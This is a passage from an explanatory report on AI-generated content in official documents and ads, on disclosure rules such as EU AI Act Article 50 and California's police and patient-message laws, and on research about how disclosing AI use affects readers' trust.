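People tend to take in a picture at a glance, and official visuals seldom come with sources to check. A reader can follow a footnote in a report, but a map on social media has no link to the forecast data and a police photograph has no link to the camera file. Readers therefore judge these images by who posted them. An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that many people would assume the picture of Levy Armstrong was accurate because it came from a verified government account.

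Even obvious fakes fool some viewers. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that many people mistake parody for real content because "they're scrolling quickly, and they just don't pick up on the clues".

The Idaho map and the Westbrook photograph both contained gibberish, which is the easiest kind of error to spot. If the map had shown real towns in the wrong places, or the photograph had only been missing a bag of powder, it might still be online. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often such errors occur. Mistakes will also become harder to see as image models get better at producing text.

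Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Mellen that staff can miss even obvious mistakes, such as invented place names and stray logos, if nobody has told them what to look for. In November 2025 the weather service's office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a forecast image with misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini model. The agency did not confirm that AI had made the image. It does not prohibit AI in material for the public, but said it does not commonly use it there.

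Chris Gloninger, a former television meteorologist, noted that the Idaho forecast was mild and doubted that the agency would use generative AI when public safety was at stake. That is only partly reassuring, because the agency has lost hundreds of employees in a year, and a short-handed office most needs a quick map when a dangerous storm is coming.

### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

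Political campaigns now use AI images deliberately and on a large scale. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads. These figures come from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter.

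Researchers at Wesleyan University tracked AI-made political ads during the campaign. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 ads by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them, up from 33 ads and about $20 million in May. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) put the total at 220 videos and $137 million by 11 October. Only 27% of them had a disclaimer about AI, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026), although about 30 states require one in at least some cases.

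The true share with a disclaimer is probably even lower. The researchers find ads by searching for disclaimers, following news reports and watching for AI visuals themselves, so they are more likely to find an ad with a disclaimer than one with convincing AI footage and no disclaimer. In the September count, undisclosed ads made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, so campaigns spent about 1.6 times as much on the average undisclosed ad as on the average disclosed one.

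AI footage without a disclaimer doesn't always mislead viewers. Some campaigns used AI to replace stock footage, such as a shot of two people shaking hands. Voters lose little from this, since actors would have staged the original. Another ad showed Senator John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman, which most viewers would take as a joke.

Ken Paxton's campaign for a Texas Senate seat went much further, with an ad that showed an AI-generated likeness of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender. Paxton posted the ad on his own account, so voters knew who was responsible for it, but Talarico had never given the monologue. Talarico replied, "They are lying about a candidate in this race."

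In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, Greenwood reported. And 84% objected to an AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate. But Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, told Rogelberg that voters who recognise an ad as AI may still absorb its false claims, and that others may stop believing anything.

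### A checking procedure for visuals

Before an organisation publishes a visual, someone other than its maker should do the following:

1. Ask how it was made and get the file behind it. For a chart, this is the data and the code, and for a photograph it is the file from the camera. If a chart or map came from an image model, redraw it from the data.
2. Recompute the plotted values. Run the code again, then measure a few bars on the finished page. If the 50% line is 100 mm above zero and a bar is 90 mm tall, the bar shows 45% (90 ÷ 100 × 50). If its label says 41%, one of the two is wrong, and the data will show which.
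3. Compare every place name with a reference map, such as the national mapping agency's. Check that the place exists, that it is in the right position and that its figure matches the record.
4. Keep the original image where nobody can overwrite it, and edit only a copy. Add logos with an ordinary photo editor, or put them beside the picture.
5. Record each alteration, including who made it, with what software and why. Then compare the final version with the original.

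Software can help with the last comparison by subtracting one image from the other, pixel by pixel, if both are the same size and line up. The result is black wherever the two are identical. On the Westbrook photograph, only the badge should have shown up, but the altered packages would also have been visible at once. Saving a picture in a compressed format also leaves faint specks across the result, so the checker should look for recognisable shapes.

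Most of these checks take a few minutes per visual, though checking every name on a detailed map takes longer. A weather office can check the names once and reuse the base map for years.

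## Deciding what must be disclosed

Once an organisation has checked a document and its pictures, it has to decide whether to disclose that AI helped to make them. If it does, it should ideally also tell readers what AI was used for. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required disclosure for some texts and images since 2 August 2026. The article has a wide scope, but a company that has properly reviewed an AI-written text can usually publish it without a label.

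The duty falls on the deployer, which is the organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority. An employee who types the prompt is not a separate deployer. A company outside the EU has the same duty if it expects people in the EU to see the result.

### Four questions about a text

The duty applies to public-interest text, which means text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain each part of this phrase. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national regulators will probably follow them until it does. An organisation can work through four questions:

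1. Did AI generate or manipulate the text? It is enough if AI changed parts of an article that a person wrote.
2. Was the text published? It has to be open to a fairly large, indefinite number of unrelated readers, whether or not they pay. Private letters, intranet pages and messages to a small closed group don't count.
3. Does it aim to inform the public? It has to convey knowledge, opinions or facts, which rules out a fantasy novel.
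4. Is the subject a matter of public interest? The Commission includes politics, public services, justice, health, the environment and consumer safety, along with any economic, scientific or cultural development that the public may debate. An ordinary product description falls outside, unless it makes claims about matters such as health or sustainability.

If any of the four answers is no, Article 50(4) does not require a label. If all four are yes, the organisation must tell readers about the use of AI by the time they first see the text, unless an exception applies. One narrow exception covers uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, such as an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat.

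The first question is hard to answer when a model only edited the text. Companies that supply AI systems don't have to mark the results of "standard editing", such as grammar correction and light polishing, but that exemption is in a different paragraph of the Act, and Article 50(4) does not repeat it. The Commission's examples suggest that the two paragraphs don't match exactly. The Commission lists AI translation among the minor alterations that suppliers need not mark. But it also lists an AI-supported translation as a text that needs no label because a person reviewed it, and that review would be unnecessary if translation never counted as manipulation.

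Labelling an article because software corrected a comma would be unreasonable, and regulators are unlikely to require it. But a text may need a label even if the software company didn't have to mark it. Once a model has paraphrased or restructured a text, the safe course is to answer yes to the first question and check whether the review exception applies.

### What counts as a review

A text must meet two conditions to qualify for the exception. A person must have reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it.

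The Commission describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance, including at least a check of the facts, by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including the reliability of its sources. Both requirements come close to a substantive review.

According to the Commission, neither a spelling check nor quick approval by a manager who has not engaged with the content is enough to qualify for the exception. A written editorial policy doesn't count unless somebody applies it. The exception also does not apply if a second AI system reviews an article and a human editor then corrects only the grammar.

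Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The name and contact details of whoever holds it must be easy to find, though a company may put them in its website's terms and conditions. Few readers look there, so the public may not find out who is responsible, despite having a formal right to know.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) requires little record-keeping. Organisations can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. News organisations that already follow professional standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the staff and procedures that ensure review. They don't have to document individual reviews.

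These records show that a company has reviewers, but not that anyone reviewed a particular text. If a regulator asks about one report, the completed table from that report's source check is far better evidence. Keeping the dated, approved version also helps, because the company can compare it with what it published.

That comparison matters because the exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after sign-off. Under the EU rule, Deloitte's last-minute use of AI to shorten a case summary would have called for another review, since shortening a legal summary can change its meaning. The Commission does not discuss a second review, but one should presumably restore the exception, because a person would have examined the text that readers receive.

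### The stricter rule for deepfakes

Article 50(4) also covers deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would wrongly seem authentic. According to the Commission, the subject need not exist, as long as it plausibly could. The deployer also need not intend to deceive anyone.

Human review does not remove this duty. An evidently satirical or artistic work may carry a less intrusive label, but it still needs one. If a European ministry used AI to add tears to a realistic picture of a protester and posted it without a label, calling it a meme afterwards would not excuse the omission. Even the less intrusive label would be allowed only if the joke was evident to the people who saw the picture.

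Unlike AI-written text, a deepfake can also need a label even if nobody publishes it. In one of the Commission's examples, a company makes a video in which a realistic AI likeness of its chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results. The company must label that video, but it could post the same congratulations as AI-written text on its intranet without a label.

### A ministry's report, a recall notice and a board paper

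Suppose a ministry in an EU country publishes a consultancy's report on penalties for benefit claimants, and a model drafted parts of it. The report informs the public about a public service, so the answer to all four questions is yes, but it is difficult to work out who has to label it.

The consultancy used the AI, so it is the deployer. The Commission treats a consultant's advice to a client as unpublished, but that should not exempt a firm that wrote its report for publication. The ministry may have no duty if it only distributes the report. The Commission gives a similar example of a company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI. A ministry that specifies which AI tools the consultancy may use, and for what, has more control, so it might also count as a deployer. The contract should therefore specify who reviews the text, who labels it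 if necessary, and who holds editorial responsibility. *EU AI Act Update*, from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, similarly recommends that the labelling duty fall on whoever makes the decisions.

Under the EU exception, the report can go unlabelled only if it was reviewed. A review that missed errors may still count, since honest reviewers do miss things, as Deloitte said its staff had. But fact-checking is the minimum, so a regulator could reasonably decide that a review in which nobody looked up the sources does not qualify.

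Suppose a company recalls a kettle because its handle can come off, and has a model draft the notice for its website. The notice concerns consumer safety, so it is public-interest text. A product-safety engineer compares the model number, production dates and instructions with the company's records and corrects one date. If the company takes editorial responsibility and gives its contact details, it can publish the notice without a label. Letters to individual buyers are probably private correspondence, which doesn't need a label either way.

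The marketing team might then ask a model to turn the notice into a short social media post. If the model leaves out the production dates, customers can't tell whether their kettle is dangerous. The company must either have someone review the new version or label it, but only the review would help those customers. If the post includes an AI-generated picture that misrepresents the kettle, the picture needs a label even if the engineer has approved it.

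An internal board paper needs no label under Article 50(4) because it isn't published, even if a model wrote every word and no one checked the text. The directors may still need to know how it was written and checked before they vote on, for example, closing a factory, so a board should have its own rule on disclosure. If the company later copies a passage into its annual report, it has to ask the four questions again. The Commission expressly includes reports with investor information on a listed company's website.

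### Labels for readers and marks for software

Article 50(2) puts a separate duty on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and place them on the market. They must add a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or metadata, to AI output and make a means of detecting it available. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text.

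The provider's duty still applies after a person reviews the text. The reviewed recall notice could therefore carry a hidden mark but no visible label, and both companies would comply with the law. A deployer that must label a text can't rely on the hidden mark, because readers must be able to notice the disclosure without special software.

The two duties also started on different dates for some systems. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that this delay did not apply to deployers, who have had to label deepfakes and public-interest text since August. Text that a model wrote in July also needs a label if the organisation publishes it after 2 August, unless the exception applies.

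The grace period has now expired. On the same day, a ban took effect on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban carries larger fines than the marking and labelling rules.

A company that breaks the marking or labelling rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €4 million would pay at most €120,000.

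Enforcement has barely begun. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Poland's AI office, which started work on 28 October, as the first national enforcement body to be fully set up. It adds that common EU technical standards for marking were unfinished when the duty took effect.

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the finished code of practice as adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* web page. Signing doesn't prove that an organisation complies, but regulators will concentrate on whether signatories have kept to the code. Organisations that haven't signed must justify their own methods and can expect more requests for information.

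Signatories that must label a text can use a free EU icon or an equivalent built around the letters "AI". They can put it near the headline and, where appropriate, label only the part that AI wrote or changed. In user tests across several member states, icons with a word such as "modified" were clearer than those without.

### Police reports and patient messages in California

California has two laws that treat human review in opposite ways. The governor signed the first, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Section 13663 of the California Penal Code requires police agencies to have a policy for official reports generated wholly or partly by AI. Each report must name the AI program and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer who prepared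 the report must sign it.

A police report needs an AI label even when an officer signs it, because the report is partly testimony. A defence lawyer may question the officer about what he saw, and needs to know which words the officer wrote. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the software makes this hard to tell, and that keeping the first draft would help courts and supervisors compare it with the final report. The California State Senate press release on SB 524 says agencies must keep the first draft for as long as the final report. In *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, the law firm LCW interprets the law more broadly and tells agencies to keep every draft. It adds that an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement, and that the software must record who used AI, who edited the report and which video the report drew on.

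California's other law, AB 3030, covers messages about a patient's clinical information. A clinic that uses AI to generate one must say so and explain how to reach a human. But section 1339.75 of the California Health and Safety Code removes both requirements if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. JD Supra's *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* notes that the law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills.

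This difference makes sense. A patient asking whether to stop taking a tablet mainly needs the right answer from someone qualified, and can complain to a medical board if the doctor is careless. A defendant needs to test one particular officer's memory, and having a colleague check the report is no substitute.

### Courts, journals, China and an online forum

Courts have set different rules for disclosing AI use. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person would check whatever it had drafted. American lawyers already vouch for a filing by signing it, even without such an order. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any litigation document that contains AI-generated content, even if a lawyer has checked that content. The declaration is unnecessary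 if a model only suggested changes and a person made them.

Scientific journals generally expect authors to disclose their use of AI and to take responsibility for what they publish. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors to describe their use of AI when they submit a paper. It does not allow them to list a model as an author, because a model can't take responsibility for the work. The Nature journals don't require authors to disclose AI-assisted copy editing.

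China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, put more of the work on technology companies. AI services must add visible labels to several kinds of output and hidden labels to the files' metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels, and users who post AI-generated content must declare it. A service may give unlabelled output to a user who asks for it only if the user accepts the duty to label it and the service keeps a log for at least six months. Reviewing the text does not exempt a user from the duty.

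The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has stopped relying on authors to disclose AI use. It used to require a note at the top of AI-written posts. According to the policy it published on 3 July (EA Forum, 2026), some people added notes when they had used AI only for research, or not at all, while others posted low-effort AI text under a note claiming that they had substantially edited it. Now an AI-text detector scores each post, and the site adds one of three labels, from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written", or no label. Authors can dispute a label, and the moderators have set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label.

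In the comments, one user objected that the policy targets the wrong thing, because someone can restate a model's false research in their own words and need no label. Another replied that readers can judge an argument for themselves but can't see whose words they are reading, and wanted to be told when there was "an AI in between". Each is right about some documents. The first objection fits the Birmingham police report. Almost none of these rules would have applied to it, because a person apparently wrote the sentence about a match that never happened.

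US securities law makes chief executives and finance chiefs responsible for their company's annual and quarterly reports. They must certify that they have reviewed each report and that, as far as they know, it contains no materially untrue statements. There appears to be no general rule that a company must also tell investors when a model drafted a filing. An American company that publishes the same report for European investors may therefore have to consider for the first time whether to label it as AI-written.

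The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Who must disclose | What triggers the duty | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, public-interest text | Deployer | Publishing AI-generated or AI-manipulated text | Human review or editorial control, plus editorial responsibility |
| EU, deepfakes | Deployer | Realistic AI image, audio or video that seems authentic | Legal authority to use it against crime; satire and art get a lighter label |
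| EU, machine-readable marks | Provider | An AI system produces text, images, audio or video | Standard editing, no substantial change, or legal authority to use it against crime |
| California, police reports | Police agency and officer | AI generates any part of an official report | Review and signature do not remove it |
| California, patient messages | Clinic or other health care provider | AI generates a message with clinical information | A licensed provider reads and reviews it |
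| Canada's Federal Court | Party filing the document | AI-generated content in a litigation document | AI only suggested changes that a person made |
| Medical journals | Authors | Use of AI in preparing a paper | Varies by journal; some exempt copy editing |
| China | AI services, platforms and users | AI-generated content | A service may omit the visible label if the user takes on the duty |
| EA Forum | The site itself | A high enough detector score | A lower score or a successful dispute |
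| US securities filings | Nobody, under any general rule | Nothing | Not applicable |

### Does the EU exception go too far?

One criticism of Article 50(4) is that the review exception leaves most corporate text unlabelled. Nobody seems to have measured how much, but the Commission's examples support the criticism. The Commission lists AI-generated sustainability reports on a listed company's website as exempt once professionals in relevant functions, such as compliance, have reviewed them. Large companies have lawyers and managers approve such reports anyway, so they will rarely need a label if they check the facts properly. Some may wrongly believe they are exempt without such a check.

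Readers also learn very little from a missing label, so it is almost no help to someone who wants to avoid AI-written text altogether. The label may be missing because a person wrote the text, because a model wrote it and an expert checked every figure, or because the company broke the law.

The usual defence is that responsibility matters more than a label. This is convincing for a recall notice, because the customer needs the right production dates and a company that will answer for them, and an "AI" icon provides neither. According to the code of practice, labels are meant to show a text's artificial origin, not whether it is trustworthy. A city could comply with Article 50(4) by publishing an unchecked AI-written flood warning with a correctly placed icon, even if the warning listed the wrong streets.

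The exception also gives companies that want to avoid the label a reason to check their facts. If every AI-assisted text needed the label, a carefully checked report would carry the same one as an unchecked report, and the rule would give companies no reason to pay for a review. The label would soon be on so many documents that readers would probably ignore it.

But this defence depends on the review being real, which is hard to verify because a company can comply with the code's record-keeping rules without keeping any evidence that someone reviewed a particular document. A European version of Deloitte's Australian report could easily have appeared without a label, because everyone involved believed somebody had checked it.

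Human review and editorial responsibility are also a weaker reason to omit a label when readers care whose thinking they are reading. A minister can publish an AI-written opinion article without a label if her staff have checked the facts and her party takes editorial responsibility. Readers may accept this as they accept speechwriters. But if they think the article shows how she reasons, checking the facts does not correct that impression.

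The EU was right to give review more weight than labelling, but it should have required a record of each review for documents that affect people's safety, money or rights. California already makes police agencies keep an AI draft alongside the final report, so such a requirement is practical. Organisations can keep these records voluntarily and give readers more useful information than the label "AI". The kettle company could add two sentences to its notice: "An AI model drafted this notice from our fault records. Our product-safety team checked the model number and production dates on 3 December."

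## How disclosure changes readers' trust

The kettle company's two sentences are honest and useful, but they will probably make some customers trust it less. The fall in trust after readers learn that an author or organisation used AI is called the disclosure penalty. Researchers usually measure it by giving everyone the same text and telling only some of them that the writer used AI, so any difference in trust comes from the disclosure.

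### Thirteen experiments on admitting AI use

In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published 13 experiments on disclosing AI use, with more than 5,000 participants. In every one, disclosing AI use reduced trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, the university's summary (Ober, 2025), reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. These percentages are presumably differences in average trust ratings, not the share of people who stopped trusting.

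In the grading experiment, some students were told that a teaching assistant had done the grading, and others were told nothing about it. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently readin Schilke & Reimann (2025) on “The transparency dilemma”*, notes that students trusted the professor less in the AI version than in either of the other two, so delegation alone doesn't explain the lower trust.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people were told that AI had only proofread the text, or that a person had reviewed its output. It also fell among people who often used AI themselves, though less among those with a positive attitude to it.

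Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job the way people expect. For example, students expect a professor to read their essays, so the professor gains little trust by reading them but can lose a lot by admitting to doing something else. The admission also draws attention to a practice students might never have thought about.

Schilke and Reimann tested this explanation on an official document in a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked 94 Americans to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them the managing director's letter dismissing a co-worker. Half the participants saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other half saw a loading symbol instead. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group, 15% lower than the 2.81 in the second.

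Ratings varied a lot within each group, and the group averages differed by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who hadn't seen the disclosure would be more trusting about 63% of the time, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve. The disclosure lowered trust on average, but many people who saw it trusted the director as much as those who didn't.

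Participants who saw the disclosure also rated the director's methods as less typical, and the director as less committed to the job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think that people first see the method as unusual, which makes them question the director's commitment and authenticity. They measured these impressions but did not vary each one separately, so they acknowledge that this order is a guess. If they are right, the trust penalty should shrink as AI drafting becomes normal.

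Some people already see nothing wrong with using AI at work. In the same paper, Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people about a personnel manager who said she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and only 76 had concerns.

### The kind of text and the share written by AI

A dismissal letter is personal to the person who receives it. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) compared personal writing with other kinds, using 18 texts that ranged from a letter to a friend in hospital to instructions for new equipment. Each of 261 Japanese participants read four texts and rated the supposed author of each. They then learned what percentage of the text AI had written or edited, saw those sentences highlighted, and rated the author again. The researchers analysed 990 of these pairs of ratings.

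GPT-4o wrote every text, with light human corrections, and the researchers assigned the percentages at random, from 0 to 100%. Texts labelled 10% were therefore no better than those labelled 90%, so the experiment tests the effect of the label alone.

The table shows the estimated change in trust per question, on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Kind of writing | 10% AI | 50% AI | 100% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
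| Describing facts (a disaster report, instructions) | −0.1 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Exploring a question (a policy analysis) | 0.0 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Persuading (a campaign speech, an apology) | −0.1 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Imagining (a story, a poem) | +0.1 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| Reflecting (a diary entry) | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Personal messages (thanks, encouragement) | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.0 |

These figures are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients, assuming that Nakano and colleagues centred and rescaled the AI share and the readers' AI literacy in the usual way. Without this assumption, the coefficients would imply that trust fell sharply even when readers learned that a text contained no AI writing, but many of those readers praised the author.

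Only personal messages differed reliably from factual texts in how much trust they lost. In personal messages, AI labels also reduced how caring the author seemed by more than twice as much as in factual texts. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology letter labelled as 10% AI-written. But the share of the text labelled as AI-written affected trust more than the kind of text did. A factual report labelled as entirely AI-written lost more trust than a thank-you letter labelled as half AI-written.

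Readers' comments help explain this. Many who saw an AI share below 50% described AI as a helpful assistant. Of the 103 comments about laziness or lack of effort, 77 came from readers who saw a share of 50% or more. Other readers reasonably asked whether the author had verified the information in the disaster report.

Trust probably fell more in these studies than it would in ordinary life. People who rate an author, learn that the author used AI and then answer the same questions again can guess that the researchers expect a change. Few documents outside the studies also highlight the AI-written sentences.

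### What readers think when nobody tells them

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) studied AI's actual role in a text separately from the role readers believed it had played. They showed research paper abstracts to 69 people with a background in statistics, computer science or machine learning. Each abstract came in three versions: the original, the original edited by a model, and one the model had written from the paper. Some readers learned which version they had, and the rest had to guess.

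Readers' guesses about authorship were right 35 times out of 98, or 36%, when chance would give 33%. They recognised only 3 of the 33 summaries that the model had written and took 20 of them for purely human work. They still rated texts as clearer and more credible when they thought a person had written them, whether or not they were right.

Here is the average trust in each version, on a scale from −2 to +2.

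| Version | Readers who guessed | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who knew the source gave higher ratings in every row, which seems to contradict Schilke and Reimann. But the readers who guessed had to consider whether a model was involved, so they were probably suspicious. The experiment compares disclosure with suspicion, whereas Schilke and Reimann compared it with no disclosure, an omission few people would have noticed. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) concludes from the summaries study that disclosure removes readers' suspicions. That is plausible for readers who are already suspicious, but disclosure may also make other readers suspicious.

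The AI-written version got the highest trust from readers who didn't know its source and the lowest from those who did. The study had so few readers that the differences between versions could be due to chance, and it used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. But the pattern agrees with other research. Readers in Röttger and colleagues' study sent more money to writers who had used AI, without knowing that it was involved. Akpinar and colleagues also cite experiments in which people preferred AI-written answers and advertisements until they learned that AI had written them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) describes a study in which readers rated AI poems above human ones for rhythm and beauty.

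Much of the penalty for disclosing AI use comes from what readers infer about the author when they learn how the text was made, so they don't necessarily dislike AI prose itself.

### Do readers misunderstand the label?

Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label "AI-generated" made people rate news headlines as less accurate, even if the headline was true or a person had written it. They proposed that readers infer too much from the label, as most assumed that a machine had done everything. When the researchers explained that AI had only helped with a draft or made it clearer, the effect disappeared, according to *The Disclosure Dilemma* by Long, Oyewole and colleagues.

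That explanation seems incomplete, because telling readers that AI only helped with a text does not solve the problem. Long and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults real posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Posts labelled as "edited" by AI did no better than posts labelled as "generated" by AI. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins likewise found a penalty for both AI-assisted and wholly AI-written messages in an experiment with 547 people.

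Nakano and colleagues' results give the idea more support, since their readers hardly penalised a factual text with a 10% label. Perhaps readers easily miss a single word but notice a percentage and highlighted sentences. But Schilke and Reimann's proofreading disclosure was clear enough, and it still reduced trust. Misunderstanding therefore explains some of the penalty, and a precise label should reduce the penalty but not remove it.

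Another explanation is that readers' trust in a text depends on the other texts they see. Jakesch and colleagues (2019) found that when people believe human and AI texts are mixed together, they distrust the ones they suspect are AI-written. They called this the "Replicant Effect". As AI text spreads, readers could also come to distrust honest human authors, which would make a statement that no AI was used valuable.

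That had not happened to the CDC when Long and colleagues ran their experiment in December 2024. A label denying any use of AI produced no statistically significant increase in how credible participants found the posts, compared with no label. The researchers also report that people didn't suspect AI unless a label mentioned it.

In a newer study, readers' suspicion was concentrated in books about generative AI. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, collected in early 2026, and found that 4.4% of them accused the book of being AI-written. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and under 6% in each of the seven other categories, which included gardening and American history. Some of these accusations may be correct, because the books about generative AI were often self-published and several reviewers pointed to chatbot replies pasted into the text. Dibia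 did not vary the mix of texts that readers saw, which a test of Jakesch's idea would require.

### Trust in the author and belief in the content

Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarises an experiment in which an AI label on a news article lowered readers' trust in the publisher but didn't change how accurate or fair they thought the article was. The effect was strongest among people who normally trusted the news.

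AI-written text can also stay persuasive when it is labelled. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a public policy. Some were told that an AI model wrote it, some were told that a human expert did, and some saw no label. The AI label didn't make the argument less persuasive. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels did lower perceived accuracy but had few wider effects.

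Lin and Zhang tested AI labels on science posts with 433 people and found that the label made correct posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. The label was therefore a poor guide to which claims to doubt, though lower trust would be a good result if it made readers more careful with bad information.

Disclosure may also distract readers. Long and colleagues asked participants questions about the CDC posts and concluded that those who saw an AI label knew 17% less. That overstates the effect, because the 17% is a drop in the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. Participants averaged 79% correct overall, and lowering the odds by 17% from that level would give about 76%.

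### Disclose it, or risk being found out

An organisation can lose trust by disclosing that it used AI. If it says nothing, others may still find out. According to Schilke, the worst outcome is when a third party reveals the AI use, for example after running the text through an AI-text detector.

Long and colleagues had one group rate the CDC posts without any mention of AI. The group then read that, according to news reports, the agency had used AI for such posts and decided not to disclose it. Their trust in the CDC was half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than that of participants who had seen an AI label from the start. The early label reduced the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points but had no effect on trust in the agency.

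*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) reports a similar result from a preliminary experiment with 997 people. An AI byline made no significant difference to credibility, but revealing hidden AI use afterwards reduced it.

These figures are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose the following:

- Disclosure costs 0.18 points of credibility for certain, and no trust in the organisation.
- Exposure costs 0.50 points of trust in the organisation, and concealment that succeeds costs nothing.
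- A point of either kind is equally bad.

If p is the chance of exposure, the expected loss from concealment is 0.50 × p. Disclosure is better when this exceeds 0.18, which happens when p is above 0.18 ÷ 0.50, or 36%.

| Chance of exposure | Expected loss if concealed | Loss if disclosed | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.18 | Concealment |
| 36% | 0.18 | 0.18 | Equal |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.18 | Disclosure |

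The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. The threshold falls to 18% if the organisation cares twice as much about its own reputation as about the credibility of one post. It is higher for someone like Schilke and Reimann's professor, who loses 16% of students' trust by disclosing. If the professor loses 24% when exposed, which is a guess, disclosing is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is above 67% (16 ÷ 24).

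An organisation also publishes many documents, and if readers discover undisclosed AI use in one, they may trust all of them less. Suppose each document has an independent 3% chance of exposure and lost trust doesn't return. The chance that at least one of n documents is exposed is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which passes 36% at the fifteenth document. A council that publishes a report every month would reach that point in its second year. Someone who uses AI for a single letter has much less to fear, so self-interest is a weak reason for individuals to be honest about it.

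The calculation leaves out any fine for breaking a disclosure law and the effect on readers, who can't decide how carefully to check a document if they don't know how it was made. A low chance of exposure therefore doesn't justify concealing the use of AI. Long and colleagues instead recommend that health agencies avoid AI unless its benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

Schilke and Reimann point out that if a disclosure rule is poorly enforced, people who comply lose readers' trust while those who hide their use of AI keep it. They recommend combining a mandatory rule with serious enforcement, and telling people that AI use is normal. An employer could convey that AI use is normal by stating once, publicly, which documents its staff draft with AI.

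### Four wordings for one report

Suppose a city publishes a report on lead in school drinking water, and an AI model drafted the results chapter. The city could disclose this in four ways.

| Wording | What it adds for a parent | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "AI was used in preparing this report." | Almost nothing, since AI may have written the report or corrected its spelling | One-line notes on news articles |
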